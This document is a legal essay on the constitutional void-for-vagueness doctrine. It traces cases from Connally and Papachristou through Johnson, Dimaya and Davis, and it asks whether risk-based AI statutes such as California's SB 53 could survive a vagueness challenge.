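# Void for Vagueness and Laws That Require Estimating Risk, from Johnson v. United States to AI Catastrophe

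## The constitutional rule against vague laws

Under the United States Constitution, a law is void for vagueness if people cannot tell what it forbids or if officials can apply it as they please. The rule is a particular problem for laws that depend on estimates of risk. Suppose a legislature orders companies to take precautions once a disaster becomes likely enough. A company may decide that the danger is below that threshold, and a prosecutor may disagree. The question is then whether the law can punish the company for misjudging how likely the disaster was. This question now matters in practice to developers of artificial intelligence, because California based SB 53, its statute on the most capable AI models, on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage.

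Courts derive the rule against vague laws from the Constitution's two due process clauses, although the Constitution never mentions vagueness. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking anyone's "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth holds state and local governments to the same standard (Congressional Research Service, *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law*, 2025). The reasoning is that a government denies someone due process if it jails them under a rule they had no way of knowing.

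Justice Clarence Thomas disputes this derivation. He has argued that the early cases behind the doctrine concerned ambiguous laws, not vague ones, and that the judges were only applying the rule of lenity, under which courts read penal statutes narrowly. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the Texas Law Review, explains that an ambiguous statute has a finite number of possible meanings, often two, while a vague one has no set meaning that anyone can discern. Thomas has not persuaded a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court, which continued to apply the doctrine in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), voiding a sentencing clause that made judges estimate risk.

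### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

A law is void for vagueness if it fails either of two requirements. It must give ordinary people fair notice of what conduct it punishes. It must also contain enough of a standard to prevent arbitrary enforcement, in which an official or judge decides by personal preference.

The classic statement of fair notice comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connally v. General Const. Co.* (1926), a dispute about wages on bridge work. Oklahoma law required contractors on public projects to pay at least "the current rate of per diem wages in the locality". A violation carried a fine of $50 to $500 or three to six months in jail, and each day counted as a new offence. General Construction paid some of its labourers $3.20 a day. The state labour commissioner put the current rate at $3.60 and threatened to prosecute, although his survey of employers around the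 town of Cleveland had found daily wages from $3 to $4.05.

The Court found the statute uncertain in two ways. "Current rate" could mean the lowest wage in that range, the highest, or something in between, and the statute did not specify which. "Locality" added to the uncertainty because it had no clear boundary. Oklahoma's supreme court had defined it as "near the place" or "neighborhood", but the justices thought this only offered contractors "a choice of uncertainties". Two people walking away from the bridge would probably disagree about where its locality ended. The Court held that a law denies due process when people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application". Justices Holmes and Brandeis agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the company was not breaking the law by any measure available near Cleveland.

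In *Connally*, the Court acknowledged that it had upheld some statutes that required judgements of degree on which people might differ, where the wording had a technical meaning familiar to the people it governed or a settled meaning in the common law. Laws about risk always involve degree, so whether they survive a vagueness challenge depends in large part on how broadly courts read that concession.

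The vagrancy ordinance in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) gave people in the Florida city even less guidance than Oklahoma's wage law gave contractors. It allowed up to 90 days in jail, a $500 fine or both for a long list of people, including "rogues and vagabonds", "common night walkers", "habitual loafers" and persons "wandering or strolling around from place to place without any lawful purpose or object". Officers had arrested two white women and two Black men who were driving from a restaurant to a nightclub, and charged them with "prowling by auto", a phrase that appears nowhere in the ordinance. The officers denied that the racial mix in the car had influenced the arrests. They said the car had stopped near a used-car lot that burglars had broken into several times, though there was no evidence of a break-in that night. In another of the arrests,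 police charged a man with loitering because he was standing in a driveway, though they admitted that he was there because they had told him to stand there.

Justice William Douglas, writing for the Court, found that the ordinance failed both parts of the test. People who go for a walk because they can't sleep would not guess that night walking could be a crime. Read literally, the clause on people who neglect lawful business to spend their time where alcohol is sold would cover many members of golf clubs. The police could also choose whom to arrest. A conviction did not require any intent to do something unlawful, a requirement that might have protected innocent walkers.

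A decade later the emphasis moved to the second part of the test. California had made it a misdemeanour to loiter or wander the streets and refuse an officer's request to identify oneself and account for one's presence. A state appeal court had read this as requiring "credible and reliable" identification, and in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law because of that phrase. Police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years. Prosecutors charged him twice and convicted him once. At oral argument the state's side confirmed that a suspect broke the law unless the officer was satisfied with the identification. Depending on the officer, a jogger without papers might get by with a name and address, or might have to answer a series of questions about his route.

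After a dozen stops, Lawson must have expected the police to ask who he was. But he could not know which answer would satisfy the next patrolman, and the patrolman had no standard for judging it. The Court described the need for "minimal guidelines to govern law enforcement" as a more important part of the doctrine than notice to the citizen. A defendant's familiarity with a risk law may therefore not defeat a vagueness challenge. A company with a large legal department can know an AI statute thoroughly and still object that the regulator has only instinct to guide enforcement.

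### Who defines the offence

A concern about the division of power underlies the worry about enforcement. Legislatures are supposed to decide what counts as a crime. When they use words with no content, somebody else has to decide, usually after the event and with a particular defendant in view. In *United States v. Reese* (1876), the Supreme Court warned against a legislature that would "set a net large enough to catch all possible offenders" and leave the courts to decide whom to hold. Douglas quoted the passage when ruling against Jacksonville, adding that the large net there benefited the police. In *Kolender* the justices cited the same passage as the source of their demand for guidelines.

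The fullest account of the reasoning is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), which concerned a demonstration outside an Illinois high school. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that vague laws trap innocent people and leave "basic policy matters" for police officers, judges and juries to settle case by case. He added that when a vague law affects speech, people unsure of what it prohibits will avoid saying things they have a right to say.

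The Court has used the point about legislatures to explain why guidelines matter, but it has not made the point a separate test in any of these decisions. The point still matters for risk laws, because how much danger the public should accept in exchange for a useful technology is clearly a basic policy matter. A statute that banned "excessive" danger without saying how much is excessive would leave that choice to whoever brought the first prosecution. But legislators do not have to settle every detail. In Rockford, the Court was satisfied that the city council had made the basic choices, although it left some judgement to the police on the spot.

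### What vagueness is not

People often call a law vague when they object to something else about it, such as its breadth. A broad law covers a great deal of conduct, but its wording can be plain. Lawyers call a law "overbroad" if it covers conduct the Constitution protects, whether or not its wording is clear. A clear law can also be unconstitutional for other reasons. In *Grayned*, Rockford had charged the demonstrators under two ordinances, one of which banned picketing within 150 feet of a school during school hours, except in labour disputes. Its wording was clear, but the justices struck it down because it treated labour pickets better than other pickets, which violated the guarantee of equal protection.

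A law can be strict or hard to obey without being vague. If the speed limit on an empty highway were 15 miles an hour, drivers would resent it but understand it. A ban on any detectable mercury in a factory's waste water might close the factory, but its owner would still know exactly what the ban required. So a developer who argues that an AI statute reaches too many models, or costs too much to comply with, has not yet argued that it is vague. Difficulty and vagueness overlap in one situation, when the hard part of obeying is finding out which side of the legal line one is on. Laws that depend on an estimate of risk are prone to this.

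The cases also refer repeatedly to scienter, a requirement that the accused knew, intended or consciously disregarded something before the state can punish them. Scienter can help to save an imprecise law, because it makes people less likely to be convicted for breaking the law by accident and gives the government one more thing to prove. Rockford's other ordinance, on noise near schools, applied only to people who acted "willfully", and Marshall counted that in its favour.

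A facial challenge claims that a law is invalid in itself, regardless of the defendant. Lawson brought one, and his victory invalidated the statute for everyone. An as-applied challenge contests only a law's application to a particular party on particular facts. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a rule against conduct that "interferes with, impedes or disrupts" the use of a campground. A court held the rule too vague to apply to a man who sat quietly outside his tent without clothes, but the government could still enforce it against someone who blocked the access road. Courts generally prefer as-applied challenges and disagree about when to allow facial ones. Justice Byron White, dissenting in *Kolender*, would have barred facial challenges whenever "any fool would know" that some conduct falls within the law.

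### Reasonable speeds

Courts have mostly upheld laws that require drivers to go at a reasonable speed, even though such laws don't specify where the offence begins, as a posted limit of 65 does. Two careful people could differ by ten miles an hour over what is reasonable on a given bend. Many drivers are subject to both kinds of rule. Vermont's speed law, according to the Vermont State Highway Safety Office's *Vermont Speeding Law Highlights*, combines a general limit of 50 miles an hour with a duty to go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent" given the actual and potential hazards. In *Smith v. State*, a Florida court gave the usual justification that lawmakers can write numbers for foreseeable conditions but cannot anticipate everything that might make driving dangerous.

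The U.S. Supreme Court drew the distinction that saves these rules, between an imprecise standard and no standard at all, in *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971). Cincinnati had made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a manner "annoying to persons passing by". The Court said a law may hold people to an "imprecise but comprehensible normative standard", but it struck down the ordinance for setting no standard, because conduct that annoys one passer-by may not annoy another. A rule requiring a reasonable speed does set a standard, since the driver and the officer can both look at the rain, the traffic and the curve ahead, and argue about the same facts. Rockford's noise ordinance survived on similar grounds, though the Court thought the question close. The ordinance did not specify how much disturbance was too much, but a jury could decide whether the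 noise had disrupted normal school activity or was about to.

The Montana Supreme Court was stricter in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). In 1996 a patrolman ticketed Stanko for driving a nearly new Camaro at 85 miles an hour on a dry rural road, on a clear Sunday morning with almost no traffic. Montana then had no numerical daytime limit. It required a speed no greater than was "reasonable and proper", and listed factors for drivers to weigh, including traffic, brakes, the road surface and the view ahead. The attorney general could not name a speed that would have been lawful at that spot, and he conceded that about 190 officers each used their own judgement. The court declared the rule void as a speed limit. It noted that the rule did not say how much weight to give each factor, and that drivers would need to do the work of highway engineers, calculating sight lines and stopping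 distances, to work out a safe speed.

*Stanko* is weak authority outside Montana because the court relied on the state's own constitution and split 4–3, as Deseret News reported in *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998). The court's complaint about engineering is still the part of the decision a critic of AI risk laws would most want to borrow, since estimating the chance of a catastrophe is much harder than estimating a stopping distance. But the critic would also have to explain why the court left the state free to use its reckless and careless driving laws, neither of which depends on a number, to prosecute motorists who endangered others. The legislature later adopted numerical limits but kept a duty to drive no faster than is "reasonable and prudent" under the conditions, as the Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* shows.

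## The case that a law may not rest on imagined risk: Johnson and the decisions that followed

The clause that the U.S. Supreme Court struck down in *Johnson v. United States* made judges estimate the danger of a crime as people typically commit it, whatever the defendant had done. Judges therefore had nothing concrete to look at, unlike a driver who can see the road when choosing a reasonable speed.

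### The clause and the sentence

Federal law forbids felons to possess firearms, and at the time the usual punishment was up to ten years in prison. The Armed Career Criminal Act raised the sentence to between fifteen years and life for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or a serious drug offence. A judge's classification of one old conviction could therefore determine whether a defendant faced at most ten years in prison or at least fifteen.

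Some felonies were easy to classify as violent. A felony counted if its legal definition included using, attempting or threatening physical force against a person. Burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives counted because Congress had listed them. The residual clause, which followed the list, added any felony that "otherwise involves conduct" posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

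Samuel Johnson's sentence depended on that clause. The FBI began to monitor him in 2010 because it suspected his white-supremacist organisation of planning terrorism. He told undercover agents that he had made explosives and meant to attack the Mexican consulate in Minnesota, and he showed them an AK-47 and more than a thousand rounds of ammunition. After his arrest he pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a felon. Prosecutors asked for the longer sentence, counting his earlier Minnesota conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun as one of three violent felonies. The trial judge agreed and gave him fifteen years.

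The justices took the case to decide whether possessing such a shotgun came within the clause. After the first argument, they asked both sides to return and argue whether the clause was constitutional. Six held that it was unconstitutional, in an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia, who had been calling the clause vague in dissents since 2007. Justices Thomas and Anthony Kennedy would have kept the clause and ruled only that possessing the shotgun was not a violent felony. Justice Samuel Alito dissented. The rule against vagueness applies to laws that fix sentences as well as to laws that define crimes, so it did not help the government that Johnson obviously knew he was not allowed a gun.

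### How a judge had to estimate the risk

What Johnson told the undercover agents and what he had done with the shotgun were irrelevant when the court classified his shotgun conviction. Under the categorical approach, which the Supreme Court adopted for the Armed Career Criminal Act in *Taylor v. United States* (1990), a judge looks at how the law defines the earlier crime and ignores how the offender committed it.

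The Court had practical reasons for this, though it can seem perverse. The Act refers to a person's previous "convictions", not to violent things the person has done. A sentencing judge would also struggle to reconstruct an event from many years before, and if the offender had pleaded guilty, there might be no record of the facts. Later decisions added a constitutional concern. The Sixth Amendment guarantees trial by jury, and a judge who made new findings about an old crime to lengthen a sentence might be taking over the jury's work.

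The approach worked well enough for most of the Act, because a judge can read a statute and see whether force is part of the crime's definition. The residual clause, however, covered crimes that "involve" risky conduct. A definition alone doesn't show how risky that conduct usually is, so judges had to imagine the risk.

Scalia's main example was attempted burglary, which the Court had considered in *James v. United States* (2007). Alphonso James had been convicted in Florida of trying to burgle a dwelling. To classify that conviction, a judge started with the legal definition of the crime. Florida's attempt statute covered "any act toward the commission" of a crime, which might have included buying a crowbar. But for attempted burglary, the state's supreme court had required an overt act directed at entering or remaining in a building.

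After this routine legal research, the judge had to picture the ordinary case, meaning the way people usually attempt a burglary. Because forcing a window does not in itself hurt anyone, the judge also had to imagine what would happen next. The majority in *James* imagined violence breaking out after a police officer, a security guard or a neighbourhood-watch volunteer spotted an armed intruder, or after a homeowner gave chase. Scalia, in dissent, imagined the occupant shouting "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running away. A judge had to choose between such stories before deciding whether the risk was serious enough.

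The Supreme Court did offer an argument in *James* for the more violent story. Every burglary begins as an attempt, but the only attempts that count under the Act are those that led to a conviction, and most of those were interrupted. Many completed burglaries involve no confrontation, so the typical person convicted of an attempt may have created more danger than the typical successful burglar. But this shows only that interruptions were common among these offenders. The two sides disagreed about how often an interruption leads to violence, which the argument doesn't address.

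### Two unknowns at once

The Court in *Johnson* objected that the clause left judges uncertain about both how to measure the risk a crime posed and how much risk was enough.

Scalia asked how a court should identify the ordinary case of a crime, borrowing a list of possible methods from Alex Kozinski, a federal appeals judge: a statistical analysis of reported decisions, a survey, expert evidence, Google or "gut instinct". The statute did not specify one. A judge classifying witness tampering, for example, could picture someone offering a bribe or someone making a threat, and the two carry very different risks.

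The phrase "serious potential risk" did not specify how much risk was enough. Because of the word "otherwise", courts had to read it in light of the four listed types of crime, which were a poor guide because their risk varied from case to case. A burglar may enter an occupied house at night or an empty one in the afternoon. An extortionist may threaten to break someone's legs, or may write a letter threatening to reveal an affair. To compare another crime's risk with the list, a judge first had to imagine an ordinary case of each crime on it.

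An example with invented figures shows how the two problems combine. Suppose one judge believes that 5 per cent of attempted burglaries end in injury and another believes that 1 per cent do. Suppose also that some judges would call a 2 per cent chance of injury serious, while others would require 10 per cent. Attempted burglary then counts as violent only before a judge who holds both the higher estimate and the lower threshold. A defendant who draws that judge gets at least five more years and cannot show that the judge misread the statute, because the statute contained neither number.

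Scalia wrote that each uncertainty "may be tolerable in isolation". An imprecise threshold may be tolerable because a jury that knows what the defendant did can decide whether the danger was serious, much as it can decide whether a driver was going too fast for the rain. In a later case the Court confirmed that an imprecise threshold alone does not make a law void. It has been less definite about the ordinary case. If Congress had specified a 5 per cent chance of injury, judges would still have had to find out what usually happens in attempted burglaries, and the word "may" leaves open whether a criminal sentence could depend on that finding.

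Scalia also argued, as he first had in *James*, that the list of crimes made the law harder to understand. The phrase "shades of red" is clear by itself, but it becomes confusing at the end of a list that runs "fire-engine red, light pink, maroon, navy blue", because navy blue is not red and the reader starts to wonder what the writer meant by "red". In the same way, a list that included both arson and extortion by post made it harder to tell what Congress meant by a serious risk. Scalia used the comparison to explain why *Johnson* did not threaten the many criminal laws that refer to a "substantial risk", almost none of which attach the phrase to a confusing list.

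### Four attempts to find a test

Between 2007 and 2011 the Court decided four cases about which crimes the clause covered, and *Johnson* treats their failure to produce a workable test as evidence that none existed.

In *James*, the Court compared attempted burglary with the most similar crime on the list, completed burglary, and found the risks similar. This gave lower courts little guidance on other crimes, since most don't closely resemble any of the four listed. Scalia made this point in dissent by asking whether drunk driving was more like burglary, arson, extortion or a crime involving explosives.

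The Supreme Court considered drunk driving the following year, in *Begay v. United States* (2008). Larry Begay had threatened his sister and aunt with a rifle. He had a dozen New Mexico convictions for driving under the influence, which becomes a felony there on the fourth offence, and the trial judge counted the felonies as violent. The Court accepted that drunk driving is extremely dangerous, noting that alcohol-related crashes had killed more than 17,000 people in the United States in 2006. But it held that the clause did not cover drunk driving, because a crime had to resemble the listed ones "in kind as well as in degree of risk", and those typically involve "purposeful, violent, and aggressive" conduct.

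Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned in *Begay* that the Act was meant to identify people who might deliberately point a gun and pull the trigger. Drunk drivers are careless with other people's lives, but that does not make them likely to shoot anyone. Under a test based on risk alone, reckless polluters and sailors whose inattention causes accidents would also have counted as armed career criminals. Breyer's approach was sensible as policy but did little to clarify the clause, because a judge still had to imagine how people typically commit a crime before deciding whether it was aggressive. The listed crimes are also not much more alike in kind than they are in risk. Three years later the Court described the test as an addition to the statute's text and confined it to crimes of strict liability, negligence or recklessness.

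In *Chambers v. United States* (2009), the Court had to decide whether people who commit the Illinois crime of failing to report to prison are likely to be violent when the authorities come for them. Relying on a statistical report from the U.S. Sentencing Commission, it found that these offenders were not significantly more likely than others to attack or resist the people arresting them, so the clause did not cover the crime. This looks like the most promising of the four methods because it used a count of real cases instead of an imagined ordinary case.

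Few crimes have a comparable report, so the statistical approach failed to generalise. Scalia estimated that tens of thousands of state and federal offences lacked one. Existing studies might have flawed methods, concentrate on rarer forms of the crime or contradict one another. Someone must also decide what to count, because one statute may cover several kinds of conduct and the injury rate depends on which of them the researcher groups together. The Supreme Court had conceded in *Chambers* that courts must "choose the right category" of behaviour and that the choice is sometimes not obvious.

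*Sykes v. United States* (2011) showed the problem with judging risk by category. Indiana made it a crime to flee from the police in a vehicle, and the Court held that the clause covered it. The majority cited injury statistics, but only to confirm what it regarded as common sense, that a driver who flees is defying officers who are present and is doing so in a vehicle that can kill. Yet the Indiana law applied to everything from a high-speed chase to a failure to stop as soon as an officer signalled. Common sense may be enough to judge that chases are dangerous, but not to judge whether a chase is the ordinary way of breaking that law. Scalia and Justice Elena Kagan both criticised the majority's use of statistics in their dissents.

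By the time of *Johnson*, the Court had tried analogy, the character of the offence, statistics and common sense. None of these settled whether a judge assessing Johnson's possession of a shotgun should consider only the chance that the weapon goes off by accident while someone has it, or also the chance that its owner later uses it in a robbery. The statute listed burglary and extortion, which suggested that the injury could come some time after the criminal act, but it did not indicate how long after.

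Thomas thought a risk was too remote if it arose only when the offender chose to do something more, such as loading the gun and pointing it at someone. He cited Minnesota and Wisconsin cases in which the police had found short-barrelled shotguns locked in a cabinet, in the boot of a car or without a firing pin. His approach would have settled Johnson's case, which is some evidence that the clause was not quite as vague as Scalia thought. But it deals only with remoteness, and would not have helped a judge decide whether the typical offence involved a car chase or a slow stop.

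The majority concluded that "nine years' experience" had produced guesswork, and added that lower courts disagreed even about what question to ask. It overruled *James* and *Sykes*, which had both rejected the argument that the clause was vague. It noted that neither decision had followed a full argument on vagueness, and that both had considered only the imprecise wording, not the ordinary case.

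The government replied that some crimes were plainly dangerous, so the clause must have clearly covered at least those. Scalia doubted that there were many. One of the government's easy examples was Connecticut's crime of "rioting at a correctional institution". The state defined it to include any disorder, strike or other organised disobedience, so it could cover a food fight in the cafeteria or prisoners passively refusing to move, though its name suggests violence. Scalia added that a vague law does not become valid because it clearly covers some conduct. He cited *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), in which the Court had struck down a ban on "unreasonable" prices although some prices would be unreasonable by anyone's standard.

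### An imaginary market in Kentucky

Scalia relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *International Harvester Co. v. Kentucky* (1914) for the distinction between real and imagined conditions. Kentucky had prosecuted and fined the company in three counties for agreeing with other manufacturers to sell harvesters above their "real value".

The state arrived at this phrase by accident. An 1890 statute banned combinations that fixed prices. The constitution of 1891 required legislators to stop trusts from pushing prices above or below real value. In 1906, after tobacco growers complained that a combination of buyers was underpaying them, the legislature allowed farmers to pool their crops and hold out for more. Kentucky's highest court reconciled the three by treating every combination as lawful unless it fixed a price above or below real value. The court defined real value as market value "under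 fair competition, and under normal market conditions".

To obey the law, International Harvester had to work out what its machines would have sold for if the combination had never existed and nothing else had seriously disturbed the market. Its prices had risen 10 to 15 per cent since 1902. According to its witnesses, the cost of materials had risen 20 to 25 per cent over the same period and the cost of labour more than 27 per cent, which would seem to justify the increase. The state replied that the company could not count the cost of materials, because the combination had enabled it to buy them more cheaply from a subsidiary.

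Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the calculation was impossible. People can usually find out what something sells for, but what it would have sold for "in an imaginary world", with different competitors and buyers under different influences, was "a problem that no human ingenuity could solve". He distinguished this from the usual uncertainty about what a jury will decide. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Court had allowed a criminal law that made businesses estimate a matter of degree, but that law, Holmes explained, "deals with the actual". Making sellers guess the price in an imaginary market, at the risk of prosecution, demanded "gifts that mankind does not possess".

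*International Harvester* goes further than *Johnson* in one respect, because its objection to imaginary conditions does not depend on the categorical approach or on old convictions. Kentucky was prosecuting the company for its own agreement and prices. A critic of AI risk laws could therefore cite the case against a statute that required a developer to compare its own model with a world that does not exist. The case is less useful against a statute that requires forecasts. Nobody could ever have observed Kentucky's harvester market without the combination, but people can see whether a predicted disaster happens and can sometimes check forecasters' records.

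### Without the list of crimes

*Johnson* left some, but not all, other federal laws with similar wording open to attack. The federal sentencing guidelines contained a residual clause with the same words, but in *Beckles v. United States* (2017) the Supreme Court held that the guidelines could not be challenged as vague because they are advisory. They influence a judge's choice of sentence within limits that Congress has set, but they do not fix those limits. The clause therefore survived, even though it relied on the same imagined risk that had made the statute unconstitutional. By the same reasoning, a government guideline that merely encouraged AI developers to estimate the chance of a catastrophe would probably be safe from a vagueness challenge, as long as no penalty depended on it.

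The Supreme Court's *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) concerned whether James Dimaya could be deported. Dimaya, who came from the Philippines, had lived lawfully in the United States since 1992 and had two California convictions for first-degree burglary. Immigration law makes deportation nearly certain for a non-citizen convicted of an "aggravated felony", a term that includes certain crimes of violence. The definition of a crime of violence had its own residual clause, which covered any felony that "by its nature, involves a substantial risk" of someone using physical force against a person or property in the course of the offence.

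By five votes to four, the Court held that this clause was void as well. Kagan, writing for the Court, called both *Johnson* and its application here straightforward. The government accepted that judges had to picture the ordinary case, and nothing in the clause explained how to find it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who cast the fifth vote, observed that California burglary covered everyone from armed intruders to door-to-door salesmen "peddling shady products". The amount of risk required was also no clearer, since Kagan saw little difference between a "substantial" risk and a "serious potential" one.

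The government pointed to three differences in the wording. It said the danger had to arise "in the course of committing the offense", so judges could not speculate about later events. Kagan replied that this hardly mattered, because the danger in an ordinary crime arises during the crime. The clause also referred to physical force instead of physical injury, which the government said removed a step from the reasoning. But the Court had already defined physical force as force capable of causing pain or injury, and the hard step was picturing the conduct. Once a judge had decided that a typical offence led to a shooting, it was easy to infer an injury.

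The remaining difference was that the new clause had no list of crimes before it. The comparison with shades of red suggested that the list had caused the trouble in *Johnson*. If so, a clause without a list should have survived, and Chief Justice John Roberts argued along these lines in dissent. Kagan agreed that the listed crimes had not helped judges, but denied that they had caused the vagueness. If they had, she reasoned, the Court could simply have used *Johnson* to tell judges to ignore them.

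This mattered because it reduced the argument against residual clauses to two elements, an imagined case and an undefined amount of risk. It also suggests that the choice of adjective matters little. Replacing "substantial" with "material" or "serious" would do little to help an AI statute that made courts assess an imagined situation, and a statute that concerned a real situation could keep "substantial" without much harm.

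The government asked for a more lenient test because deportation is a civil matter. Kagan and three colleagues refused because deportation is such a severe penalty, while Gorsuch doubted that civil laws in general deserved more leniency. He also declined to join the part of Kagan's opinion holding that the clause required judges to use the ordinary case. He wanted to leave that question for a case in which the parties had argued it, and he wrote the opinion that decided it the next year.

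### Why the Court would not repair the clause

Maurice Davis and Andre Glover robbed a series of petrol stations in Texas. Their convictions for robbery and conspiracy already allowed sentences of up to 70 years for Davis and 100 for Glover. Prosecutors also charged them under section 924(c) of the federal criminal code, which adds prison time for using a gun in a "crime of violence". The minimum was five years, or seven for brandishing the gun, and a second violation carried at least 25. Each man brandished a short-barrelled shotgun in two of the charged crimes, which added 35 years to each sentence. Davis received more than 50 years in total and Glover more than 41.

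In *United States v. Davis* (2019), one of the two gun charges was secure because it rested on robbery, whose legal definition includes force. The other rested on conspiracy to rob and could stand only under the residual clause of section 924(c), which was almost identical to the one in *Dimaya*. The Supreme Court struck that clause down too, again by five votes to four. Stanford Law School's *Vagueness Dooms Oft-Used Tool to Enhance Sentences* (2019) called section 924(c) a hammer that prosecutors had used for three decades to obtain sentences of 25 years or more.

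For years, nearly everyone, including the government, had read the clause as requiring judges to imagine the ordinary case of an offence. The government now conceded that the clause was unconstitutional on that reading. It asked the Court to read the clause differently, so that a jury would decide whether Davis and Glover's own conduct had created a substantial risk of force.

Gorsuch accepted that this reading would cure the vagueness and that the practical objections from *Johnson* did not apply. Section 924(c) concerns the crime for which the defendant is on trial, not an old conviction, so the jury has already heard the evidence and could easily answer one more question about it. The majority had no constitutional objection to a jury judging the danger of a real robbery after the event. These concessions matter as much for AI laws as the result does, because they came from the justices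 who were most willing to strike down risk clauses.

The majority objected that Congress had not written such a law. The word "offense" appears once in the definition and governs both the clause on force and the residual clause. Everyone agreed that in the clause on force it meant a type of crime, such as robbery in general, and the majority saw no reason for it to mean a particular robbery a few words later. To show that one word can have both meanings, the government's lawyers gave the example of a "youthful gun crime", defined as an offence that has use of a gun as an element and "is committed by someone under the age of 21". Gorsuch agreed that wording like that would make the double meaning clear, but found nothing similar in section 924(c). The phrase "by its nature" suggested that the residual clause also referred to a type of crime, since the nature of a crime is what it normally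 involves. The Justice Department's own rule on early release denied it to inmates whose offence was dangerous "by its nature or conduct", which implied that nature and conduct were different.

Related laws supported the same conclusion. Dozens of federal statutes use the term "crime of violence". Some borrow the definition in section 924(c) and others the one at issue in *Dimaya*, apparently at random. On the government's reading, a jury would have looked at the real facts when someone gave another person a gun for a violent crime, but a judge would have imagined a typical offence when someone gave a minor a handgun for the same purpose. Congress had copied the *Dimaya* definition into section 924(c) in 1986 and gave no sign that it wanted the copy to have a different meaning.

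The majority also worried that the government's version would cover too much. Section 924(c) originally applied to a gun used in any federal felony, and Congress narrowed it to violent crimes in 1984. But most felonies become dangerous when the offender is carrying a gun, so a test based on the real facts could have brought nearly all of them back in. The government said that selling counterfeit handbags while armed would not count as a violent crime. Gorsuch wondered how a jury would know that, since the seller understood the risks of the trade and had decided to bring a gun.

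Finally, the government argued that courts should adopt any reasonably possible reading that keeps a statute constitutional. Gorsuch answered that the Court had done this to narrow criminal laws, but never to widen them. The proposed reading would have punished people who committed a normally peaceful felony in a violent way, whom the clause had not previously reached. He admitted that it would also have spared some people who committed a normally violent felony peacefully. But he objected that if courts extended a criminal statute to save it, defendants would have no warning of the new meaning and judges would be doing Congress's work. In *U.S. v. Davis*, Debold (2019), who had filed a brief on Johnson's side four years earlier, welcomed this refusal to write a "better" law than the one Congress had passed.

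Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the dissenters, thought the clause already referred to real conduct and that the majority was striking down a valid law. The justices in *Davis* thus disagreed about what Congress had written, not about whether a law may punish people for creating a real danger.

The refusal to repair the clause has less force against state laws such as California's SB 53. Federal judges generally have to accept a state supreme court's reading of its own statutes, as Holmes did in *International Harvester* when he treated Kentucky's patchwork of provisions as if the legislature had enacted it as a single law. If California's courts read an ambiguous duty as applying only to a developer's actual model and actual decisions, a federal court would have to judge the law as they read it. Accepting the state court's reading did not save the law in *International Harvester*, because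 that reading had created the imaginary market.

Congress could also have fixed section 924(c) itself. Gorsuch mentioned a bill that would have applied it to any felony that, "based on the facts underlying the offense, involved a substantial risk" of force. Congress could instead have named the crimes and left risk out of the definition. For further models, Gorsuch referred Congress to the dozens of state and federal laws, collected in the dissent, that punish people who create a substantial risk of harm.

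## The case that words such as "substantial risk" are ordinary law

The laws that Gorsuch offered Congress as models depend on an old principle that people who endanger others can go to prison for misjudging how great the danger was. The case usually cited for it is *Nash v. United States*, which involved the turpentine trade. In it, Holmes (1913) rejected a claim that the main federal antitrust law was too vague to enforce as a criminal law. A year later, he found Kentucky's rule on harvester prices impossible to obey.

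### Holmes and the turpentine conspiracy

The American Naval Stores Company of Savannah, Georgia, traded in turpentine and rosin. Prosecutors charged its president, Nash, and several colleagues with conspiring in 1907 to restrain and monopolise trade, both crimes under the Sherman Act of 1890. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants planned to ruin competitors by forcing prices down and selling below cost. Under the alleged plan, they would buy heavily at other ports but stay out of Savannah, the country's main market. This would lower the Savannah price, which they also used to set what they paid elsewhere. Prosecutors also alleged false grading, fraudulent warehouse receipts and attempts to bribe competitors' employees.

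The Sherman Act did not specify how much restraint of trade was criminal. In cases against Standard Oil and American Tobacco, the Supreme Court had read the Act as covering only agreements that restricted competition "unduly". Nash and his co-defendants argued that this made guilt a matter of degree. They said a businessman might honestly judge his plan to be lawful and still go to prison because a jury that knew less about the trade disagreed.

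Holmes accepted that this could happen but saw no constitutional problem. The law is full of cases, he wrote, in which "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree, meaning as the jury later estimates it. A wrong estimate could even lead to the death penalty. Whether a killing was murder, manslaughter or an accident had long depended on how dangerous the act was, judged by common experience in the circumstances the killer knew about. A man who killed someone by driving a car furiously into a crowd might be guilty of murder however little he expected anyone to die, and one who killed someone by driving carelessly down a street might be guilty of manslaughter even if he thought he was being prudent.

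Holmes said little about why this is fair, but his examples suggest a reason. The driver can see the crowd and knows how fast he is going. He doesn't know exactly when a jury would call his driving criminal, but he can slow down if unsure. The old test Holmes quoted for these cases was whether "common social duty" would have suggested more careful conduct.

In the driving examples somebody has died, but many risk laws apply before anyone is hurt. Defenders of these laws can cite *Nash* here too, because Holmes held that the government did not have to prove that the conspirators had done anything beyond conspiring. A jury might therefore have to judge how badly a plan would obstruct trade before anyone carried it out.

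*Nash* is less helpful on arbitrary enforcement, because Holmes was answering a complaint about notice. He recognised that prosecutors might inflate small dishonesties into a federal conspiracy, but his remedy was "conscience and circumspection in prosecuting officers". Since *Kolender*, the Court has required the law itself to limit what officers can do, so a government defending a risk standard needs more than *Nash* to show that the standard limits them.

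The Court reversed the convictions of Nash and his colleagues for another reason. The trial judge had allowed the jury to convict them on any one of the alleged methods, including false grading, which by itself proved only cheating.

### A truck in the Holland Tunnel

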